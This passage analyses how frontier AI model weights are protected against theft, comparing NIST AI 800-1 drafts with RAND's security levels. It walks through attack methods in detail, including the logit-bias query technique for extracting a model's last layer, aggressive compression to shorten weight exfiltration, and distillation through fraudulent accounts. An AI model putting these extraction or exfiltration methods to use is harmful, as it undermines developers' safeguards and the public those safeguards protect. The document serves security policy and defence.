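A company can also cap the total data that leaves its data centre. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. A strict cap could cut off paying customers, but text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a company that compresses its models' answers can set the cap lower.

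Compression can help the thief too. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed models much further than companies do for everyday use, because a thief does not need the compressed copy to run well. The thief can unpack it later and repair most of the damage with further training, at far less cost than training from scratch. The researchers estimate that thieves could compress models by 16 to 100 times with little loss in performance. Their main tests used small models, so the figure for a trillion-parameter model is uncertain, although they found signs that larger models are easier to compress.

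With 16-fold compression, the 2-terabyte model shrinks to 125 gigabytes, and copying it takes about 28 hours instead of 18.5 days. Brown and colleagues also give a formula for the thief's chance of success, (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the defender's fixed probability of detecting the theft each day and *T* is the number of days the copying takes. With a 5 percent chance of detection each day, the thief would succeed about 39 percent of the time without compression and 94 percent with it.

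Limits on outbound traffic are still useful, but a company that sets them based on the full size of its model will overestimate how long a theft would take. The limits also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

### Extracting a model through queries

In an extraction attack, the attacker sends requests as a customer and learns about the model from the answers, without breaking in. The first draft cites one example, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which recovered the last layer of weights from commercial models.

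The last layer turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a score for every token, or fragment of text, in the model's vocabulary. The internal list is much shorter than the list of scores. In LLaMA 65B, an open model used to test the method, 8,192 internal numbers produce 32,000 scores, so the scores can vary in only 8,192 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for more than 8,192 different prompts will find that the new lists are combinations of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives the model's width, which is the length of its internal list. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then gives the last layer, except that its columns remain mixed together in an unknown way.

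Commercial APIs did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fifth token for reference. They then compared the probabilities, subtracted the bias and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary.

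With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models. Recovering the last layer cost $4 in queries for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the layer's width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct.

The attack showed that outsiders could cheaply extract exact weights from a commercial model, but only those in the last layer, which are not enough to run it. In LLaMA 65B, that layer holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

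*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of AI service security, distinguishes this kind of exact extraction from functional imitation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the original model's answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) makes a similar distinction and classifies the last-layer attack as "component extraction". Functional imitation is a form of distillation, a common and often legitimate way to train one model on another's output.

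Imitation has become the larger practical problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. These claims come from a competitor of the accused companies and from a rival government, but they are consistent with each other.

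Limits on outbound data do little against imitation, because the company sells the model's answers. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes more generally that each query may look plausible on its own even when a suspicious pattern builds up over many. Companies therefore have to monitor traffic as a whole and look for accounts that work together.

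They can also withhold the most useful material. A model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before answering, is especially valuable for training another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began by early July 2026 and tried to extract this reasoning without a break-in. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54.0 percent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and outside attackers may find methods it did not try.

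An imitation usually performs worse than the original model, but it can still be dangerous because it may learn the original's skills in cyberattacks or biology without its safeguards. Using fraudulent accounts to copy a capability of concern probably fits the first draft's definition of model theft, but copying by a paying customer who breaks the terms of use might not.

Imitation by customers is also a weaker reason than theft of the weights to wait before training. Customers cannot imitate a model until the company gives them access to it, so the company can train the model and address this risk when it decides whether to release it.

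### Where the procedure breaks down

The developer sets the threshold that is supposed to stop it from building the model. The imaginary company, facing a 1 in 500 risk, could decide that it now expects larger benefits from the model, raise its threshold to match, and go ahead without improving its security. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists increases in expected benefits as a reason to refine thresholds.

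A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a fixed threshold could block a model that would prevent more harm than it caused, and NIST has no authority to set one for everyone. But the company would collect most of the revenue from the model, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack, and the draft does not specify whose benefits count. It recommends considering legal and regulatory obligations, which may limit a company's choice where they exist. Otherwise, the company decides for itself whether the benefits justify the risk.

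The probability of theft is even harder to estimate, because the draft gives no method for doing so. Insurers can estimate burglary risk from past burglaries, but there is no comparable public record for model weights. One expert might put the chance of theft at 1 percent a year and another at 10 percent. If a theft has a 2 percent chance of leading to an attack, the first estimate gives an annual risk of 1 in 5,000 and the second gives 1 in 500. The company's threshold of 1 in 1,000 lies between them, so its decision depends on which estimate it uses.

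The formula from Brown and colleagues covers only part of this estimate. It leaves out the chance that an attacker reaches the weights in the first place, and it relies on an assumed daily chance of detection. The draft does not specify a period for the estimate. A 5 percent annual chance of theft becomes about 14 percent over three years, and a company may keep a model for longer than that.

Forecasts of capability add to the doubt. The institute acknowledges that a model's size, training data and computing power are imprecise guides to its performance, and that their relationship to any given risk is uncertain. Whether the guidance applies can also depend on a forecast, because a dual-use foundation model is defined partly by how well it performs dangerous tasks. Chan and Anderljung, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, asked NIST in their comments on the draft to specify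 what counts as such a model.

If a forecast is uncertain and the risk might be significant, the institute suggests measuring capabilities periodically during development. This helps, but part of the check then happens after the weights exist. If a test halfway through training reveals a dangerous capability, the company can halt the run, but the checkpoint it tested is still on its machines, protected by the security it planned for a safer model. The draft has no advice on whether to delete the checkpoint or move it somewhere safer.

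The order of the objectives obscures this connection, because measuring misuse risk is Objective 4 and comes after managing the risk of theft. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* that the objectives follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident.

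Even testing a finished model does not always show how much protection it needs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a higher level of protection as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model's capabilities required it. A developer following the first draft could do something similar before training by basing its security on the most dangerous capabilities it thinks plausible. The institute suggests a margin of safety for decisions about deployment, and a larger one where the risk is more severe or less certain, but it suggests none for the decision to train, when the developer knows least about the model.

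## What the January 2025 draft changed

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its second draft of AI 800-1 almost six months after the first. AI 800-1 still advises developers not to build a model that relies on confidentiality until they have dealt with the risk of losing its weights. But the institute removed the step of comparing that risk with their own limits before training. It also added references to security standards, advice for cloud companies, and long appendices on evaluation, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. NIST did not revise SP 800-218A at the same time, so its controls for weights did not change.

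### Objective 3, clause by clause

Both drafts deal with theft in Objective 3, which has three practices in the first draft and two in the second.

| Clause | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| When it applies | Where preventing theft is necessary to manage misuse risk | When a model poses "particular misuse risk, warranting careful storage" |
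| First step | Assess the risk of theft | Decide whether unauthorized access would pose or significantly increase misuse risk, and estimate the risk if so |
| Attackers | Assess the risk from each, based on resources, motivations, tactics and sophistication | Consider possible attackers' motivations and sophistication |
| Signs of good security | Compliance with cybersecurity best practices | The same, with SP 800-53 and the SSDF as examples |
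| Comparison with risk tolerance | Before developing a more capable model, and periodically | None |
| Rule on models that rely on confidentiality | In the objective itself | In recommendation 3.2.5 |
| When to adjust or halt development | While the risk of theft exceeds the developer's thresholds | When the developer learns that the risk of unauthorized access has increased |
| Level of security | Proportionate to misuse risk and to how much preventing theft matters | Commensurate with risk, "to the extent possible" |
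| Insiders | Measures such as limiting staff access to weights | Measures such as limiting access or two-party control |
| Reassessment | Before development, with new security in place, if the risk was unacceptable | As the developer adds security |
| Records | Evidence on theft, risk assessments before major decisions, security measures | Evidence on unauthorized access, security measures, and possibly the standards used |

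The first draft already applied only where preventing theft was necessary, so the words "(if necessary)" change less than they seem to. They do make the condition hard to miss, which helps companies that publish their weights.

The new first step matters more because it lets a company planning to publish a model conclude that theft would add nothing to the risk, and skip the rest of the objective. The company should be careful not to conclude this too early, though. Before publication it may hold weights it has not finished testing, and a thief could then get a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

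### The missing comparison

The institute also removed the thresholds that the first draft's comparison depended on. Practice 2.1 had called for developers to set a level of unacceptable risk for each threat profile. In the January 2025 draft, it calls for them to match each capability they expect the model to have with the mitigations that capability would require. Developers still assess the risk in each threat profile before training and consider their risk tolerance when they plan mitigations, but no step in Objective 3 has them consider that tolerance together with the risk of theft.

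The imaginary company has a 5 percent annual chance of theft, and its more capable model would double the risk of harm from theft to 1 in 500, above the company's threshold. Under the first draft, the company should improve its security, change the model or halt. The second draft's halt clause applies when a developer learns of "an increased risk of unauthorized access", but here that risk is still 5 percent and only the likely harm after a theft has grown.

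The other sentence of recommendation 3.2.5 might still stop the company. Under it, the company should develop a model that relies on confidentiality only if it has "sufficiently mitigated" the risk of unauthorized access, and a 5 percent chance of theft might be low enough for the old model but too high for the new one. A careful company would probably reach the same answer as under the first draft, but a less careful one might never assess whether the risk is low enough, because the second draft no longer specifies when to do so.

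The new halt clause also favors companies that don't test their security. Suppose two companies have equally weak security, and only one hires penetration testers. If the testers break in, that company has learned of an increased risk and should consider halting, while the other can carry on. Testing was optional in the first draft too, but a company still had to estimate the risk before it started training.

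The new clause is better in one respect. Under it, a company that finds an intruder on its network six weeks into a training run should adjust or halt development at that point, whereas the reassessments in the first draft might not coincide with a break-in.

### Attackers and the level of security

Assessing each attacker separately takes work, but it forces a developer to consider the capable ones. Under the second draft, a developer could "consider" attackers in general and think only about a typical criminal. The institute also dropped attackers' resources and tactics from the list of things to assess.

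The January 2025 draft keeps some of this detail elsewhere. The developer is supposed to base its assessment on the threat profiles it wrote under Objective 1. According to a footnote there, a criminal organization and a nation state may need separate profiles even if they would misuse the same capability. Resources also still count, because the cyber appendix defines sophistication as a group's access to expertise and resources.

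The phrase "to the extent possible" is harder to interpret, because it could mean what is technically possible or what a company can afford. It is also hard to reconcile with the title of the same practice, which still calls for security "sufficient to prevent unauthorized access". If a company's best defences are inadequate for the risk, the phrase seems to allow it to proceed, but recommendation 3.2.5 does not allow it to develop a model that relies on confidentiality.

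Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is to apply the phrase only to models that would be acceptably safe even if stolen. For those models, imperfect security mainly puts the company's own investment at risk. For a model that relies on confidentiality, the company should follow recommendation 3.2.5 as the stricter rule. The institute does not state this, and a company under commercial pressure could read the guidance differently.

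### Standards, two-party control and cloud companies

In its recommendations on theft, the first draft referred to "applicable cybersecurity best practices" without naming any. The January 2025 draft names SP 800-53 and the SSDF, which gives developers something to check their practices against. The endnote also cites SP 800-218A but links to its April 2024 draft instead of the final version. A developer who relied on that link would miss the final version's firm recommendation to permit only indirect access to weights.

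The January 2025 draft also cites RAND's work on model weights more often. The first draft cited RAND's 2024 report once, in the passage on assessing attackers. The second cites the report there and again beside the recommendation on large data transfers and extraction attacks, and it cites a shorter RAND publication in the biology appendix. Developers can use these references to find security measures suited to particular attackers, although NIST does not adopt RAND's security levels.

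Two-party control is much like the multi-party authorization in SP 800-218A. An appendix to the first draft of AI 800-1 already suggested requiring several employees to access a model together if it poses more severe risk. The second draft moves the idea into the objective on weights, where a security team is more likely to see it. The draft offers two-party control as an alternative to limiting access, although the two work better together.

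The second draft suggests that compute providers, such as cloud companies, protect weights with physical and cybersecurity measures and work with developers to keep those measures proportionate to misuse risk. This advice covers the inference servers that SP 800-218A leaves out.

For this to work, a developer has to tell its cloud provider something about how dangerous the model is. The provider can see how many processors a customer rents but generally can't tell whether the model running on them could help someone make a toxin. The institute does not specify what the developer should disclose or who is responsible for which protection.

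### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the misuse risk that a model adds to what people can already do without it. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a free model, the marginal risk is low even though the model's answers are harmful. The first draft already compared a model with other available tools when estimating its impact. In the second draft, NIST made this comparison part of the scope, so all of the guidance applies only to the risk a model adds.

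The cyber appendix has a worked example. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of the time attackers spend on an operation. Each operation then takes 80 percent as long, so attackers can carry out 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If these attacks currently cause $100 million of damage a year, the figure rises to $125 million, and the model's misuse risk is the extra $25 million. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be so simple. For example, additional targets may be harder to break into, or cheaper attacks may draw in more criminals.

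Now suppose attackers can already download a model that automates tasks taking up 15 percent of their time. The baseline rises to 1 / 0.85 times the original damage, or about $117.6 million. If the more capable model also covers those tasks, it adds only about $7.4 million, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

This affects how well a company should protect its weights, because the need for protection declines as open models catch up. But it also gives a company that wants to save money on security a reason to exaggerate what open models can do.

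The relevant baseline for theft is narrower than for release. Customers may already use a closed model through an API, so a thief gains mainly the uses that the developer's refusals and monitoring would have prevented. A competitor's closed model with similar abilities should not count as freely available, since it too has safeguards, unless someone has stolen it and posted it online.

If many companies rely on marginal risk, each can correctly find that its new model adds little risk to the previous one, while the total risk from all the models grows considerably. The second draft recommends updating estimates as conditions change, but each update also moves the baseline. To avoid this problem, a company could also compare its model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any recent AI models.

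### What the appendices add on stolen weights

In the biology appendix, the institute suggests that developers assessing how well someone could use a model consider the person's ability to steal the weights, along with their scientific expertise, time and access to materials. It gives three examples of non-state actors: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It treats states separately because they often have their own scientists and laboratories.

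The institute suggests that, for many chemical and biological risks, developers may not need to protect weights with "the highest levels of information security" unless they identify a threat from well-resourced actors. Basic API restrictions and identity checks can keep out unsophisticated ones. This is reasonable for a lone actor who cannot break into a data centre, but less reassuring if a more capable thief might pass the weights on.

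The appendix also describes limits to filtering dangerous biological material out of the training data. A thief with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing material, and the model may infer some of it from related biology. Filtering still makes a stolen model less useful at first, and someone without the data or skill to train a model may be unable to improve it.

The cyber appendix addresses a different kind of attacker, because people who want a model for hacking may be good enough at hacking to steal it. The institute therefore recommends that developers consider whether their security would keep out the attackers they have identified, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". This applies wherever unauthorized access would undermine an assumption behind the developer's other safeguards. For example, account bans, request filters and staged release to trusted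 users all depend on people being able to reach the model only through an API.

According to the same appendix, developers should also hire red teams to test their networks and "deployment infrastructure", which includes the servers that handle customer requests. The appendix covers these servers only as something to test. It refers developers back to Objective 3 for security practices specific to foundation models.

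Developers may not know enough about foreign intelligence services or violent groups to judge what these attackers can steal. In the biology appendix, the institute suggests that government agencies supply threat profiles and information about past incidents, while developers contribute what they know about their models. This would help developers assess attackers under Objective 3, but only if agencies are willing to share information that is often secret.

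### Unauthorized access and unauthorized use

The second draft replaces "model theft" with "unauthorized access" but barely changes the definition, which still includes bypassing security to use a model. In a new footnote, the institute distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use. Unauthorized access generally means breaking into a system to which the intruder has no access. Unauthorized use means misusing access that someone has "been granted legitimately", for example by jailbreaking a model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) or violating its terms of service.

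Model theft and misuse are worth separating because they call for different defenses. A company defends against theft with locks and access controls, and against misuse by customers with refusals and monitoring. Under the first draft's definition, someone could have argued that every successful jailbreak was a model theft, which would have made Objective 3 unmanageable.

The distinction works less well for insiders. An engineer who handles the weights as part of the job and copies them to a personal drive has misused access that the company granted. Under the footnote, this looks like unauthorized use, but the recommendations in Objective 3 treat malicious insiders as a source of unauthorized access. The word "generally" leaves room for such exceptions, and most readers would probably consider this theft anyway.

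Distillation is harder to classify because it can involve customers, false identities and ordinary questions. In 2026, for example, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese AI developers had copied its models through fraudulent accounts.

Under the footnote, a developer that distills a model through an account in its own name, in breach of the terms of service, commits unauthorized use. If it logs in with credentials stolen from another customer, it commits unauthorized access, because it has no legitimate access. The accounts in Anthropic's allegations fall between these cases, since the account holders were given access but only because they lied. One could argue that this is unauthorized access because access obtained by fraud is not legitimate, or that it isn't because the footnote's main test is intrusion and nobody broke in.

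The glossary, however, suggests that unauthorized access does not require a break-in. Millions of answers collected without permission could substantially help someone recreate a model's capabilities, which fits the glossary's definition, and the footnote refers readers there for the full definition. The recommendations support this broader reading. They include protection against extraction attacks, and the endnote cites as an example the last-layer attack by Carlini and colleagues, which used ordinary API requests and so would not qualify if a break-in were required.

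The classification of distillation affects what a company should do after discovering a large campaign. If distillation is unauthorized access, the company has learned of an increased risk and should consider adjusting or halting further development. If it is unauthorized use, the company should turn to Objectives 5 and 6, which cover safeguards and monitoring for misuse.

But Objective 6 does not fit distillation well either. Misuse in AI 800-1 means deliberate harm, and a rival that copies a model to save money may not intend harm. A team monitoring for misuse would look for requests about pathogens or malware, while someone distilling a model might ask thousands of harmless questions about mathematics and programming.

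The second draft would be clearer if it treated distillation as a separate risk. A company could then limit and monitor bulk collection of a model's answers without having to prove that the account holders had broken in or meant harm.

### What commenters asked for

When NIST announced the draft, it said the main updates included more emphasis on marginal risk, better guidance for developers of open models and more advice for the rest of the supply chain. It credited commenters as a group and did not explain why it had removed the comparison before training. The links between particular comments and changes to Objective 3 are therefore inferences from similar wording or timing.

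Several changes match comments on the first draft from Chan, Anderljung and three GovAI colleagues. They asked the institute to mention physical security as well as cybersecurity, and the second draft includes physical security in planning. They wanted requirements to reflect each developer's risks, benefits and ability to comply, and the institute added that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. They also wanted advice on cloud companies, though they suggested that developers choose responsible ones.

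Their comments on thresholds may explain the missing comparison. They objected to deciding on deployment by comparing estimated risk with a risk threshold, and preferred a broader approach that also included capability thresholds, which are rules such as "if the model can do this, we need these protections". The new Practice 2.1, which maps capabilities to mitigations, comes close to this. Once the institute had dropped risk thresholds, it had nothing to compare the risk of theft with.

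Other requests had less effect. The GovAI researchers estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the more objective parts of the dual-use definition, and asked for clearer criteria for the other parts. They suggested that the definition automatically include models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The institute kept the definition from the executive order. It also gave no method for estimating the probability of theft, although the researchers had asked for advice on making risk estimates.

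SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies with nearly 400 members, submitted its comments, *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), on the last day of the consultation. In the summary, SIIA asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking, and argued that the draft wrongly presumed dual-use models were all alike. NIST had called its objectives aspirational in the first draft. In the second, it calls them targets but acknowledges in a new footnote that some may be hard to achieve fully with current science. It also adds that individual recommendations may not suit every case, which gives companies more room to depart from them.

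The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) proposed separating predictable risks from those that depend on context. The second draft does not make this distinction, although it has separate appendices on biology and cyber. The distinction would not help much with theft of model weights, because a thief chooses the context in which to use the model.

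The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had proposed reordering the objectives to follow a model's life cycle. NIST kept the order but added a diagram showing where each objective applies, and noted that protection may be relevant at every stage. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The new emphasis on open models is consistent with that claim, but the claim alone does not establish which changes the group prompted.

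The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organization, responded to the second draft with comments titled *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. CDT called the draft "a marked improvement" and welcomed its advice for companies other than developers. It asked for more independent experts, more useful documentation and better protection of users' privacy, and made no requests about theft or open weights.

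The Center for Democracy & Technology's (CDT's) point about privacy is still relevant to distillation. CDT wants companies to monitor customers with methods that expose only anonymous, aggregated requests. Such methods might reveal a suspicious pattern across many accounts, but a company has to identify the accounts before it can close them.

### Weaker guidance or a better fit

The revision arguably weakened the guidance, through small edits that all make it easier for a company to continue. Besides removing the comparison before training, NIST softened other passages about stopping. The first draft suggested that it might be appropriate not to develop a model if safeguards were inadequate, taking theft into account. The second suggests delaying development instead. The first draft also gave developers the options of modifying, delaying or cancelling a planned release that was too risky,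 and the second omits cancelling.

One argument for the revision is that the evidence on theft is poor. Experts might disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of theft, and a company that multiplies such a guess by another guess may place too much confidence in the result. It could also choose figures that give the answer it wants. Basing protections on a model's capabilities avoids these problems, because a company can test what a model does more easily than it can estimate the chance that someone will steal it.

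This is a good argument for changing the comparison but not removing it. The first draft did not require precise numbers, so a company could have compared rough categories such as low and high. The second draft recommends considering qualitative as well as quantitative risk assessments.

The institute also did not need to remove the comparison to accommodate open models. A company that publishes its weights has little reason to estimate the risk of theft, but the first draft already excused such companies where preventing theft was unnecessary. The institute could have kept the comparison for models that rely on confidentiality, where it matters.

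CDT saw the revision more favourably. It thought the second draft gave developers better guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks when deciding whether to release it or continue developing it. That may be true of misuse in general, but for theft, the second draft seems more useful to people protecting a model that a company has already decided to build, and less useful to anyone arguing that the company should wait.

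A developer can choose to restore much of the earlier check. Under Practice 2.1, it could decide not to train a model likely to guide novices through making a dangerous pathogen until it has security expected to withstand organized criminals. Under Practice 2.2, it would then plan the time and money needed and write down concrete steps to take if its protections proved inadequate. Those steps could include halting the training run, but the developer would have to add that to the plan.

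## Whether protection follows the model's risk or the attacker's capability

Under risk-scaled protection, a developer adds security for a model's weights as the model's misuse risk rises. Under attacker-calibrated protection, the developer names a class of attacker, such as organized criminals or a leading state, and adds security until it expects that attacker to fail.

A developer can match its security to the model's risk but not to the attacker's capability, or the reverse. It may protect a more dangerous model more strongly and still not stop the most likely thief, or it may spend heavily to keep out foreign spies when the theft of its model would hurt only its shareholders.

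### What the NIST documents tie security to

SP 800-218A and both drafts of AI 800-1 tie protection to the model's risk. Besides the item on "risk-proportionate" additions, SP 800-218A recommends checking the security of development tools "at a frequency commensurate with risk". Booth and colleagues also expect a developer's approach to change as its models gain capabilities. Practice PW.1 lets a developer relax or waive a security requirement if a risk analysis justifies it.

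SP 800-218A has each developer judge threats "from the organization's perspective". To a company, losing a profitable chatbot may look worse than losing an unprofitable research model that can provide a lot of information about toxins. AI 800-1 is about harm to the public, so a company following it should treat the loss of the research model as worse.

Attackers have a smaller role in all three documents. Practice PO.5 in SP 800-218A calls for strong protection against "internal and external threats", which includes everyone but doesn't specify how capable an attacker to plan for. In both drafts of AI 800-1, the developer considers an attacker's sophistication when estimating the risk of theft, and that estimate helps determine how much security is enough. A developer that doubts a foreign intelligence service would want its model can therefore give that service little weight, and no later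 step requires the developer to reconsider.

The appendix on cyber misuse in the second AI 800-1 draft comes closest to basing protection on the attacker's capability, but it leaves the developer to identify the attackers. None of the three documents specifies which attackers the developer of a given kind of model must be able to stop.

### Two models with the same risk

The difference between the rules is easier to see with numbers. A developer can estimate the expected harm from theft by taking each class of attacker, multiplying its chance of stealing the weights by the harm if it does, and adding up the results:

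expected harm = Σ (*pₐ* × *hₐ*)

Here *pₐ* is the probability that attacker class *a* steals the weights in a given period, and *hₐ* is the average harm that follows if it does. The figures below are illustrative, and the units of harm are arbitrary. Model X might be good at helping small groups run large frauds, which a state has little use for. Model Y might be good at finding flaws in power grids, which take trained operators to exploit.

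| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.10 × 10 = 1 |
| A hostile state | 0.30 × 10 = 3 | 0.30 × 40 = 12 |
| Expected harm | 13 | 13 |
| Expected harm after controls that stop most criminals | 4 | 12.1 |

Both models start with an expected harm of 13, so a developer that looks only at the total would protect them equally. Suppose it adds controls that cut the criminals' chance of success from 0.10 to 0.01 but leave the state's chance unchanged. The expected harm falls to 4 for Model X but only to 12.1 for Model Y. If the developer is willing to accept an expected harm of 5, these controls are enough for Model X but not for Model Y.

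Now suppose it also adds much more expensive controls that cut the state's chance from 0.30 to 0.03. Expected harm falls to 1.3 for both models. The extra controls remove 10.8 units for Model Y but only 2.7 for Model X, so they are worth four times as much for Model Y, even though both models began with the same risk.

### Whether a risk estimate already contains the attacker

A defender of NIST's approach could reply that the formula is a risk estimate. A developer that fills it in properly can see that stopping criminals barely reduces the risk from Model Y. Security "commensurate with risk" would then have to include defenses against the state. On this view, the example shows only that developers shouldn't reduce a risk to a single total.

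This reply is correct in principle. It is also a reason to prefer the first draft of AI 800-1, in which developers assess the risk of theft by each actor, to the second, which is worded more loosely. A developer that only rates each model's risk as "high" or "moderate" loses the information it needs to choose between defenses.

In practice, the reply requires the developer to give a probability for each actor that it can defend to others. To do that, the developer must estimate how many groups would try to steal the model and how likely each is to succeed. If ten criminal groups each have an independent 2 percent chance of stealing a model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges in the second draft that organizations may be unable to accurately simulate a malicious actor's resources, time and expertise.

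Too few thefts are known to estimate separate probabilities of theft by criminals, insiders and several states. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

Expert judgment is the obvious substitute. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, about how feasible various attacks were for different attackers. They agreed much more about less capable attackers than about states, so the estimates are weakest for the attacker that matters most for Model Y.

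They may also be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that relies on published incidents could easily put the state's chance of stealing Model Y at 0.03 instead of 0.30. It would then estimate the expected harm at 2.2 instead of the true 13, and because 2.2 is well under its limit of 5, it would see no need for more security.

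Another way to underestimate states is to judge an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch. RAND gives the example of an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over a computer through the Chrome browser. That cost might deter a small group, but an intelligence agency may already have such a tool and be able to reuse it for very little.

The harm figures are just as uncertain, partly because stolen weights can change hands. If there is a one in five chance that a state loses control of its copy of Model X and criminals get it, the average harm from a theft by the state rises from 10 to 30, because a fifth of the criminals' 100 units is added. The expected harm after the controls that stop most criminals is then 10 instead of 4. Defenses against states can therefore matter even for a model that states have little use for.

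### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report instead bases protection on the attacker's capability. It sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and abilities behind them, and defines a security level for each.

The categories describe operations, so the same attacker can fall into more than one. A skilled hacking group's untargeted attacks belong to a lower category than its attacks on a particular company. The top two categories both involve leading states, but OC4 covers their standard operations and OC5 the few they give top priority. A developer using these categories still has to judge how much an attacker wants its model.

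| Level | Operations a system at this level should stop | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access logs, multifactor login, weight encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews, compliance with the SSDF |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates, insiders, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist groups | Copy-resistant access to weights, multiparty authorization, an insider threat program |
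| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing (encrypting weights while in use) |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND claims less certainty as the attackers get stronger. It says systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the relevant operations, but a company at SL5 could only plausibly claim to stop most of them.

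To decide which measures belong at each security level, RAND listed 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and raiding a building with armed force. It then used expert opinions to score each attack's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A measure against an attack is generally added at the lowest level where that attack scored above 1. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that wants to stop only criminals and insiders can leave out measures aimed solely at those eight.

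A developer cannot use these scores as probabilities in the formula, because they are for an average technology company with SL1 security, which a developer of advanced models should exceed. An attack also counts as successful if it directly helps the thief, even if getting the weights would take several more steps.

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2. This matters because a thief needs only one way in, and a company with strong defenses against hackers could still lose its weights to a bribed employee or to someone who finds a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. RAND therefore generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, unless a company has to move up several levels within a few years.

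RAND does not specify which level a particular model needs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which adapts the same framework to research ideas, calls its approach "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework indicates what a company would probably need to do to stop a certain attacker, but not whether it should aim to stop that attacker, which again depends on how dangerous the model is.

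RAND has since expanded the middle level in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026), which proposes 262 controls against 31 highly feasible kinds of attack by organized criminals and insiders. RAND intends companies to be able to phase them in within six to 12 months.

RAND adapted its controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that the second draft of AI 800-1 recommends, so a developer following either RAND or AI 800-1 could adopt many of the same controls. Under AI 800-1, the developer selects controls based on its own view of the risk, while RAND has already selected a set with particular attackers in mind.

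### SL3 measures and their counterparts in SP 800-218A

RAND's 2024 report lists compliance with the SSDF as one of several dozen measures for SL2, a level that RAND does not expect to stop criminal syndicates and that does not cover insiders at all. That listing refers to the general framework, however, and SP 800-218A adds controls for weights that resemble some of RAND's measures for SL3.

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, staff use the weights through an interface that reduces the risk of anyone copying them. The interface's code should offer only simple forms of access and rely on as little outside software as possible. A service that runs any code a researcher submits would fail the requirement for simple access, though it could pass as the indirect access that SP 800-218A recommends. RAND's version is stricter because it guards against the possibility that the person submitting the code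 is trying to steal the weights.

The assumption about insiders also explains why RAND's SL3 benchmark includes multi-party authorization, which SP 800-218A only gives as an example. The benchmark also includes tight control over who can use the interface. A company can't claim to stop a dishonest employee who can export the weights without anyone else's approval. Once it has decided to defend against insiders, it needs to deal with this problem whatever its estimate of the risk.

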